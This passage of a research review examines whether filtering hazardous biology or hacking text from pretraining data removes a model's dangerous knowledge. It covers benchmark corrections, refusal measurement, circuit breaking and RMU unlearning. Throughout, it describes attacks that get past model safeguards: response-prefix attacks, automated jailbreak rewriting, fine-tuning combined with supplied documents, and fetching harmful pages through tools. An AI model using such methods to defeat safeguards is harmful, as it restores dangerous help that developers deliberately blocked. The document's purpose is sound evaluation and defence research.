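EleutherAI used a stricter judge than most in this experiment, replacing the StrongREJECT rubric's rating for how convincing a response was with a rating for how correct it was. The lowest mark meant that someone following the response would almost certainly fail. The judge was still a language model, GPT-4o, with no answer key, but it was instructed to consider whether the response would work. The filtered model's weakness to few-shot prompting therefore probably involved more than a greater tendency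 to attempt an answer. The model seems to have kept enough general knowledge to write answers that the judge rated as useful.

EleutherAI also tried to make the models incompetent by training them on plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests. This could have produced incompetent compliance without filtering any training data, but it was largely ineffective. Circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, worked much better.

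### Does filtering remove knowledge but not propensities?

EleutherAI's own filtering experiments on biology had gone much better than the work on toxic text. To explain the difference, EleutherAI hypothesised that filtering can remove precise facts but not propensities, which require no particular facts. It presents this as speculation and describes its appendix as evidence for it.

The medical results fit the hypothesis well because knowledge and propensity changed separately. Filtering made the models very bad at medicine but did not stop them from attempting medical questions, and a small amount of refusal training then changed how often they attempted them. However, nobody designed the filter to stop the models from answering, so these results do not test whether filtering designed to change a propensity could do so.

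The evidence from the appendix is weaker. EleutherAI compared two sets of models, one where filtering succeeded for biology and one where it gave disappointing results on harmful requests, but the models differ in size, training data and filtering method. The filter for toxic language may also have left in most of the information needed to answer the harmful requests, in which case the experiment shows only that the filter removed the wrong material. A cleaner test would start with one model and one collection of text, filter the text separately for a body of facts and for a style of behaviour, and measure both the knowledge and behaviour of each resulting model.

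Rathi and Radford's explanation partly competes with EleutherAI's. They emphasise whether the model can recognise the removed material, while EleutherAI emphasises whether the harmful behaviour requires precise facts. The two explanations make the same predictions for medicine and abuse, because medicine has a special vocabulary and precise facts, and abuse has neither. They make different predictions about dangerous knowledge that can be expressed entirely in common words. If EleutherAI is right, filtering should still remove that knowledge, while if Rathi and Radford are right, the filtered model might be hard to train to refuse questions about it.

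A model might also work out the missing facts from text that the filter kept, which Casper and colleagues raised as an open question. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted a sentence as harmful only if it starts from a harmful effect and names a drug that causes it. They allowed sentences that start from a drug and say what it does, such as a warning that it can cause heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects.

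Li and colleagues removed all the harmful sentences and trained a model of 135 million parameters on the rest. After refusal training, the model refused direct requests for a drug that would cause harm, but an attack that supplied the first word of the response succeeded 30.6% of the time. They conclude that the model had learned to answer the forbidden questions from the permitted sentences, in effect by reversing the warnings. When they also removed every mention of a harmful effect, the attack almost never worked, but accuracy on safe questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

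The model is very small, and reversing a warning takes only one step of inference, so the 30.6% figure is weak evidence about real dangerous knowledge. But the experiment shows that the hypothesis needs a condition. Filtering can remove a precise fact only if it also removes the other statements that would let the model work it out. EleutherAI's filters targeted a whole subject instead of a single kind of sentence, which makes such leaks less likely. Filtering that broadly also had a downside in the invented world, although EleutherAI found no loss of unrelated abilities in its own models.

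### Refusals without refusal training

A model can also refuse requests that nobody trained it to refuse. Researchers gave the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models, which had not been through post-training. Measured by phrase matching, the base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models.

Base models may refuse partly because web pages now contain many conversations with chatbots, including their refusals, and these models imitate their training text. That can't be the only reason, because one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often stating that it did not understand the request or was unable to help. People often write online that they can't help or don't know how to do something, so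 a model could learn such replies from ordinary text.

The refusal rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. In an informal check, Pythia 12B, an older base model from EleutherAI, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant. With an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them. Its weights, and therefore its knowledge, were the same both times.

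A filtered model may therefore refuse a fair number of requests even if its developer never taught it to, and the number may depend heavily on how the tester sets up the conversation. Before attributing the refusals to filtering, a researcher would need to test an unfiltered model of the same architecture on the same prompts. Rathi and Radford had such a model, but someone who downloads a finished model usually does not.

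### Refusal or inability?

A low harmfulness score is similarly ambiguous, because a model can earn one by refusing or by being unable to give a harmful answer. *LJ-Bench* tried to determine which explained the low scores of Gemma-2B, the smallest of the 16 models it tested. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemma-2B's average harmfulness was only 1.1 to 1.5, both for requests as written and for requests inside one of five simple jailbreaks.

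The researchers offered two pieces of evidence that these low scores came from safety training. First, the model refused 62.9% to 92.4% of the time, depending on the jailbreak. Second, when a jailbreak worked, the model could write structured, multi-step answers, and the paper includes one about insurance fraud.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The researchers counted every response with a harmfulness score of 1 as a refusal, but a confused or empty answer might also get a 1, so the refusal rate partly repeats the low harmfulness score. The printed answer is a single example about insurance fraud, which takes little specialised knowledge, so a model could write it without knowing virology.

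Refusal was probably the main reason for Gemma-2B's low scores, and another experiment in *LJ-Bench* gives better evidence for this. Under a stronger jailbreak, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, Gemma-2B's average harmfulness score rose to nearly 4.5. A different judge scored these responses, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a model that couldn't write detailed answers would be unlikely to score that high with any competent judge.

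The same method would be less reliable for a filtered model. If a stronger jailbreak raised its score, the judge might only be giving high scores to detailed but false answers. If the score stayed low, the model might lack the knowledge, or the jailbreak might have failed. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to record whether the model refused and separately check whether its answers were true.

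### Refusal and usefulness in the same model

No published study appears to report both how often a filtered chat model refuses dangerous requests and how useful its answers are when it answers. Several come close. Rathi and Radford graded their chat models' answers for correctness, then trained the models to refuse and measured how often they did. But the questions were harmless, and the answers that the refusal-trained models still gave were not graded. The main filtered models in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* had no formal chat training and answered mostly multiple-choice questions. The paper's appendix reports a test of a filtered chat model on harmful requests, but the score combined willingness to answer with correctness.

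Li and colleagues come closest to reporting the two separately. They tested SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model from Maini and colleagues, whose pretraining data had been filtered and rewritten. It complied with almost no direct harmful requests. For jailbreaks, they reported how often SafeLM did not refuse, measured by phrase matching, and how often it complied, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini. Both rates were high. But the judge looked for content that tended to comply with the request and did not check whether it was correct, so a confident wrong answer could count in both rates.

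## Testing for the knowledge directly

Evaluators can find out what a filtered model knows by asking it questions with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics. They usually use multiple-choice questions, which also take refusals out of the measurement. The testing software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the answer, without the model writing a reply. Even a model trained to refuse gives each letter some probability, so the software can always record an answer.

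On the most widely used test of this kind for biology, one filter lowered a model's score from 53% to 40%. It is hard to say how much knowledge that difference represents, because random guessing would score 25% and always choosing the longest answer would score 46%.

### The WMDP-Bio benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry cost more than $200,000 to develop. EleutherAI used a version of the biology part, WMDP-Bio, that has 1,273 questions with four options each.

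Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the benchmark tests proxy knowledge, meaning less sensitive knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. An examiner might test whether someone could forge a banknote in the same way, by asking about paper, inks and printing presses. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a model, then wrote questions on knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.

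This screening also made it possible to test the proxy. The experts had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li, Pan and colleagues gave these to two models before and after unlearning. Each time, a model's accuracy on the unpublished questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited to four comparisons on two models, and the low scores all came from one unlearning method. A filtered model might show a different pattern.

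The benchmark's designers say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. An inability argument in a safety case depends on the first inference being correct.

### A filtered model and its twin

EleutherAI trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and more questions and answers.

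The filters use a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter discards every document that contains at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the final mixture. The weak filter does the same to the web pages, but in the final mixture it keeps flagged documents that a classifier rates as harmless, so it removed about 5% of that mixture.

In a test set of labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Discarding so much harmless text did little measurable damage. On four tests of general ability, the strongly filtered model averaged 55.5%, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

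That unfiltered model has the same design and amount of training as the strongly filtered model, so comparing the two shows how much the filter lowered the score. The unfiltered model answers 52.8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly and the strongly filtered model answers 39.9%, so the filter accounts for 12.9 percentage points. Comparing the filtered model only with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta that scores 72.4%, could make the filter's effect look like 32.5 points. The other 19.6 points reflect other differences between the models, and EleutherAI says its models had far less training data and tuning than popular open models.

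Training a twin is expensive because the developer has to pretrain a second model that it may never use. One of EleutherAI's runs took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the computing contract for all of the project's pretraining was worth $476,000. Duplicating a leading developer's largest model would cost far more.

Even with a twin for comparison, the experiment favors filtering because the filter and the test cover closely matching subjects. EleutherAI took its list of terms from papers that Li, Pan and colleagues had collected, including some they used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. This is a fair way to learn whether filtering can remove a chosen body of knowledge, but a developer working on a real threat would know less exactly what to remove.

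### Right answers without the question

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject. Suppose a question about baking has the options "salt", "sugar", "butter" and "a slow rise, which develops the gluten and improves the flavour". Most people would guess the last one without seeing the question, because question writers often take more care over the correct answer.

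EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The strongly filtered model scored lower than that, and the matching unfiltered model scored only seven percentage points higher.

To find the questions with such shortcuts, EleutherAI showed three larger models the options but not the questions. The models still chose the correct option 50% to 55% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.3, was trained on data from before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

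All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test. If they had been guessing independently, they would all have been right on only about 20. EleutherAI removed those questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

But some of the 405 shortcut questions probably do test knowledge. Sometimes only one of the four options is a true statement about biology, and a model that knows the biology can pick it out without seeing the question. EleutherAI's results suggest that this was common. On the 405 questions, the strongly filtered model scored 49.1%, against 73.3% for its twin. If the twin had been relying only on the length and style of the options, removing biology from the training data should have made much less difference.

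### Scoring each answer separately

EleutherAI's other correction is a cloze test, which never shows the model the options together, so it cannot compare them or rule any out. Suppose the question is which gas makes bread rise, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. The software adds "carbon dioxide" after the question and calculates the probability the model assigns to those words. It repeats this for the other gases and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

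Long answers would be at a disadvantage without an adjustment, because each extra token multiplies the total probability by another number below one. EleutherAI therefore averages over the tokens. If an answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its score is:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Some questions make no sense in cloze form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. EleutherAI left out 197 such questions, so the cloze test has 1,076. It is much harder than the ordinary test. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy falls from 72.4% to 46.3%, and the accuracy of EleutherAI's unfiltered model falls from 52.8% to 36.3%.

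These corrections have not become universal. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on unlearning, still measures forgetting by ordinary accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

### Practice with the format

A filtered model might also score badly because its training data contained fewer multiple-choice tests. A filter that removes biology papers may remove biology exams too, and a model can have the relevant knowledge without having learned to answer with a letter.

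Lack of practice at answering questions can greatly lower a model's score. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions before testing them on medicine. This training raised their accuracy on new questions of the same kinds from 23% to 66%. Some of that gain may be new knowledge, but most of the practice questions tested reading comprehension, so the models probably improved mainly by learning how to respond.

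To check whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format explained its own results, EleutherAI gave its unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. It first used its term list to remove any documents that might teach the filtered biology. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it. The extra practice probably helped so little because both models had already seen millions of practice questions and instructions in the final part of their pretraining.

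### How much knowledge was lost

The table gives the models' accuracy on each version of the test.

| Model | All questions (1,273) | Shortcut questions (405) | Robust subset (868) | Cloze test (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

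The strong filter's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its scores on the two subsets imply an overall score of about 39.3%, and another table in the paper gives 35.37% for the robust subset. Each discrepancy amounts to fewer than ten questions.

A raw difference between two scores understates the loss, because even a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the answers right. In their filtering experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the score for guessing from both models' scores:

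share of knowledge kept = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × 25%, so k = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%. Dividing one model's k by the other's cancels the 75%, which leaves the formula above.

Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, then tested pairs of filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP questions. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model was 5.8 points above it, which means filtering removed one third of the measured knowledge. After correcting for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to about 8%.

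Small errors matter when scores are this close to chance. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the loss could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 41%. The figure also comes from one of several filtering thresholds they tried, chosen because it did not significantly harm the model's other abilities.

Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows why a developer cannot judge a filter only by how well it classifies documents. Their most accurate classifier, on a test set of documents written by language models, was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real web pages differed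 too much from the test documents. They discovered the problem only by training a model on the filtered text and testing what it knew.

Applying the same formula to EleutherAI's robust subset gives a larger loss:

1 − (34.68 − 25) ÷ (43.20 − 25) = 1 − 9.68 ÷ 18.20 ≈ 47%

The scores in the paper's other table give 42%. Either way, EleutherAI's strong filter seems to have removed a larger share of the measured knowledge than Anthropic's did. But the two experiments used different models, filters and questions, so this does not show that EleutherAI's method is better.

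The loss is about 46% on the full set of questions and 50% on the shortcut questions. Removing the shortcut questions lowered both models' scores considerably but hardly changed the estimate of how much knowledge the filter removed. The correction for chance matters more than the choice of questions when comparing a model with its twin. Shortcuts matter a great deal when judging a model that has no twin, because nobody can subtract their effect.

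The cloze test result is very different. The strongly filtered model scored 24.4%, slightly below chance, so by this measure it lost all of the knowledge. If the filter had removed 47% of what the cloze test measures, the model should have scored about 31%. Random error is unlikely to explain the difference, since it is only a little over one point on a test of this length.

The filtered model may still have partial knowledge, enough to rule out a bad option when it sees all four but not enough to rate the right answer as more probable than the wrong ones when it can't compare them. Another possible explanation is that the robust subset still contains shortcuts that the three larger models missed. EleutherAI found some support for the second explanation when it altered the models' internal activity to make them answer correctly. This raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice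 test but not on the cloze test, and EleutherAI speculates that the alteration taught them general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

Both explanations may be partly right. The multiple-choice result suggests that the strong filter removed about half of the measured knowledge, and the cloze result suggests that the model can use very little of the rest without seeing the possible answers. An attacker asking for instructions would have no answer options to give the model, so the cloze test is probably closer to real use.

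### Medical exams and larger models

Rathi and Radford found a similar result in medicine, where they could use exams written for people. Their filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. A cloze version of the tests gave similar results. On other subjects the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

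To study how the effect changes with size, Rathi and Radford measured how well each model, including those too small for exams, predicted the text of medical articles. They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to match it

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size because filtered models improved more slowly at predicting medical text than unfiltered models did.

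The 7,000-fold figure is somewhat uncertain because it probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. They increased training text in proportion to model size, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the matching unfiltered model would have only about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in their series has 61 million.

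Predicting text is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Token filtering directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words, so it would raise the slowdown even if the model had picked up some medicine in other ways. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives loss masking an advantage on the measure, and they used the exams as a fairer test. The slowdown also doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning.

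The effect also depended on how accurate the filtering was and when it began. Even a small increase in deliberately mislabelled tokens made filtering much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than using it from the beginning. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of what the model knows.

The trend may not continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past a filter, in which case filtering would start to lose effectiveness as models grow. They call for experiments above 7 billion parameters, about the size of EleutherAI's models.

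### Low scores and weak elicitation

A low score is evidence of ignorance only if the evaluators have tried hard to raise it. The standard WMDP procedure gives the model no worked examples and no chance to reason before answering. This probably makes little difference to a small base model, but a stronger model might work out some answers if it could reason first.

EleutherAI tried several ways to elicit the knowledge, including putting 16 example questions with their answers in the prompt and searching automatically for text that would make the models answer correctly. The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, especially on the cloze test. But EleutherAI says that tests like these can give only a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case, since someone else may find a better method. It also lists the models' lack of chat training and its own reliance on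 multiple-choice questions among the work's main limitations.

All the scores above come from closed-book tests, in which the model has to rely on its own knowledge. Filtered models do much better when the prompt contains the relevant passage.

### From test scores to laboratory work

A multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts about biology, but not the manual skill and judgement that laboratory work takes, which people mostly learn by practice. A better test of hazard would measure whether a model helps a person succeed in a real laboratory.

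*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the work of building a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

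The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models of that generation were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, so a high test score does not guarantee much practical help. One reason may be that, in the participants' chat logs, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes about the specific materials a harder task required. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

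The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it could have missed a substantial effect. People with models tended to get further through each task, and they succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. They also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

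In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models seemed to help most with growing cells, which is routine biology. A filter aimed at threat-related facts might leave much of that general advice in place, and a low score on WMDP-Bio would not reveal it. To measure how much help filtering takes away from novices, researchers would have to give one group a filtered model and another group an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Hong and colleagues compared commercial models with the internet alone, so their trial cannot measure the effect of filtering.

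## When the missing information is supplied in the prompt

A closed-book test measures how well a model answers without outside sources, but people often paste documents into the prompt or let the model search the web. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied this way, so its closed-book score may understate the hazard.

### The open-book test

EleutherAI measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 scientific papers. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that experts could answer unaided and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test both closed-book and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract.

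The open-book test is easy by design, since finding a statement in one paragraph takes only reading comprehension. The result shows that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous text, but not that the model could do anything harder with that text, such as spotting an error in a paper or adapting a method to different equipment. A larger filtered model with chat training could probably do more than EleutherAI's.

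### Circuit breaking

Filtering did much better on the open-book test when EleutherAI combined it with circuit breaking. When a network reads text, its units produce a pattern of activity that can be written as a long list of numbers, or vector. Circuit breaking trains the model to keep this vector close to what it was before this training when the text is harmless, and to make it orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier vector when the text is on the dangerous subject. This is meant to scramble whatever the network would normally have computed about the subject.

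Circuit breaking can also protect against information supplied in the prompt, because the model still has to process that text. EleutherAI's filtered models with circuit breaking largely failed to answer the biology questions, even when the prompt contained the answer. On closed-book tests, filtering and circuit breaking were about equally effective when used separately. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more. Neither did much damage to general abilities.

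A circuit-broken model fails because it cannot process the question properly. Circuit breaking does not teach it to decline, so a refusal benchmark might not count it as safe.

None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text, probably because filtering leaves the model able to read that text and fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking. This combined attack is mainly a problem for open-weight models.

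### What a model adds to a search tool

Someone who can paste a paper into a prompt already has the paper. EleutherAI made the same point about search tools in a footnote, noting that people can use them without a model.

That is convincing for the open-book test, since a person holding an abstract that makes the answer trivial hardly needs a model. It is less convincing for longer work. Suppose the facts about tempering chocolate were scattered across forty technical papers on fat crystals, some in German, and the papers disagreed about the temperatures. A model could read all forty, work out why they disagree, write instructions for a home cook and explain why the last batch came out streaky. That would help the cook a great deal, even though every fact was already public.

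Developers worry about prolonged help with weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes safeguards against extended, end-to-end assistance that goes beyond what people can do without language models. Asking a model one question about one abstract is a poor test for this kind of help.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, has since changed his mind about the footnote. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that it relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He offers his own work as a counterexample, since he knows how to code yet still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock. He now says that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can supply the missing information or fine-tune on it, and he worries that his paper was too optimistic.

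One researcher's experience with code is weak evidence about biology. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives the footnote some support, since models did not significantly improve the main result for novices who already had the internet. But the trial was small, and it tested models from the same period as those O'Brien says misled him. His argument is probably strongest for harms that someone can carry out entirely on a computer, because an agent can do that work itself, whereas a person still has to grow the cells in a laboratory.

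### Working out what the filter removed

A capable model might not need the document. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* on an online forum in 2025, one commenter objected that a filtered model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science, especially if a user asked for it indirectly. The commenter argued that developers could prevent this only by removing all of physics and chemistry or weakening the model's reasoning, because the model would be using the same abilities that make it useful.

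The commenter conceded that language models might never manage this, since it resembles innovation, which they had been bad at so far. But the commenter warned against relying on that, because models might get better at innovation, as they have since 2025. The task might also take less innovation than it seems, because ordinary text contains "shadows" of the removed knowledge, such as general physics, engineering principles and news articles that mention bombs.

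Experiments on small models give mixed evidence. In Li and colleagues' invented world of drugs, a model appeared to recover forbidden answers by reversing permitted warnings. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Even their largest model, though, probably could not reason well enough to reconstruct much.

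Some evidence comes from a very large model, though it concerns hacking. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, while trying to preserve its general programming skill. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that cites Reuters, the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It is unclear from these scores why so much of the ability survived. The filter may have missed a lot of material, or a model that programs well may be able to work out much of hacking from ordinary code.

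Reconstruction is probably easier in subjects where facts follow from general principles than in those where facts come from experiments. A model that knew only about fats in general could not work out the temperature at which chocolate's glossy crystals melt. Another participant in the forum debate pointed out that humans worked out every dangerous technology once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do it again. That is true in principle, but the humans had laboratories and could learn from failed experiments.

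The standard WMDP procedure would miss most reconstruction because it gives the model no chance to reason before answering. An evaluator who wants to rule out reconstruction has to ask about the same knowledge in several ways and let the model reason at length.

### Does filtering cost too much science?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has publicly explained why the company did not think filtering training data was the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that the main attraction of filtering is that nobody would need to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if the model could not help. But removing only the text directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and Wei expected this problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei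 thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, which removed a third of the measured knowledge without significantly harming other abilities. Both accounts can be true if the remaining two thirds is still enough to make a more capable model dangerous, but Wei gave no figures that show whether it is.

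A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* complained that Wei had not said how much general biology the models lost, how carefully Anthropic built its filters, or whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks set by experts. Anthropic might have limited the damage by replacing the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring topics. The co-author said that in EleutherAI's project, replacing the flagged documents with general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

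Several proposals would keep dangerous knowledge available to the scientists who need it. The same co-author suggested making two versions of a filtered model, one for the public and one, trained further on the removed text, for registered users such as biologists. EleutherAI's paper suggests taking advantage of the model's ability to read supplied text by giving trusted users of a closed model access to a database of sensitive material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses a way to train on the dangerous text but confine what the model learns from it to particular weights, which the developer can then remove.

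Wei favoured Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as safeguards that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block potentially harmful content. Another participant in the debate went further, arguing that even a perfectly filtered model could find dangerous information with a search tool, so the developer would still need to monitor the model or train it not to misuse the tool. If the developer could do that reliably, the participant argued, filtering would be unnecessary.

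This conclusion depends heavily on the word "reliably". Anthropic itself says that no AI system now on the market has perfectly robust defences, so a model that knows less could still be safer when the monitoring fails. The argument also does not apply to open-weight models, because anyone running one can leave the classifiers out. OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

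### Why refusals matter again

A filtered model may be able to help with a harmful request once the prompt supplies the missing facts, and then it matters whether the model refuses. A refusal rate measured with those facts in the prompt is therefore much more informative about a filtered model than one measured without them.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, show how to measure willingness when a model has a tool for fetching web pages. They gave seven ordinary open-weight chat models 296 harmful requests adapted from HarmBench, each with the address of a relevant page. A model could fetch the page or answer without it, and GPT-4o judged whether the final response was harmful. The total rate of harmful responses has two parts:

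P(harm) = P(fetch) × P(harm after fetching) + P(no fetch) × P(harm without fetching)

The table gives the results for three of the models. The last three columns are percentages of all the harmful requests.

| Model | Requests where the model fetched the page | Harmful responses after fetching | Harmful, with the page | Harmful, without the page | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 60.1% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
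| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 86.8% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |

Averaged over the seven models, 74.5% of responses were harmful after the model fetched the page. That average weights all the models equally, including Mistral-7B, whose 100% rate comes from only 23 requests. Without Mistral-7B, the average is about 70%.

The formula can be used to estimate what filtering training data would change, although these models were not chosen for having filtered data. If Mistral-7B had none of the relevant knowledge and the judge counted only correct answers, most of its 59.5% would disappear and its total would fall towards 7.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's total would stay at 42.2%, because all of its harmful responses came after it fetched a page. These estimates are rough because some HarmBench requests, such as those for harassment, need no special knowledge,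 and a model that knows less might fetch pages more often.

A test of refusals in this setting has to record what the model does as well as what it writes. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases could count those cases as safe, even though the model had called the tool to get the information. Training models to refuse in plain text made some of them less likely to fetch pages for harmful requests, without stopping them from using the tool for harmless ones. But the models still made some unsafe calls, and each result comes from a single training run.

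The researchers also asked the models to summarise the same pages, and the models fetched them 95% to 100% of the time. This shows that the models could use the tool, so their lower rates on harmful requests came from the requests themselves.

A judge can also check the model's answer against the supplied page. The judge used by Nawal and colleagues saw only the request and the response, so it could not tell whether the model had used the page accurately. To test a filtered model properly, an evaluator could ask the same harmful questions with and without the page, recording both the refusals and the accuracy of the remaining answers. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so the evaluator would also need to measure accuracy after fine-tuning, with the page in the prompt.

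## Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge in unlearned models

Unlearning, like data filtering, can lower a model's closed-book score to about the level of guessing. But unlearning starts with a model already trained on the subject, so the knowledge may still be hidden in the model despite a low score. If the model is open-weight, retraining could then bring that knowledge back.

### How RMU works

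The best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark. Like circuit breaking, it changes the vectors of activity that a network produces as it reads. The developer needs a forget set, which is text on the dangerous subject, and a retain set of harmless text. When the model reads the forget set, training pushes the vector at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector. When it reads the retain set, training keeps the vector close to what the original model would have produced. Training therefore tries to minimise this total:

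loss = average of ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the vector the model now produces, h₀ is the original model's vector, u is the random vector and c sets its length. Double bars denote the distance between two vectors, and α is the weight the developer puts on preserving harmless knowledge.

After this training, a dangerous question fills the model's later layers with noise, and the model tends to write gibberish. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. It scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.4% for the original. On MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, it scored only one percentage point lower than the original.

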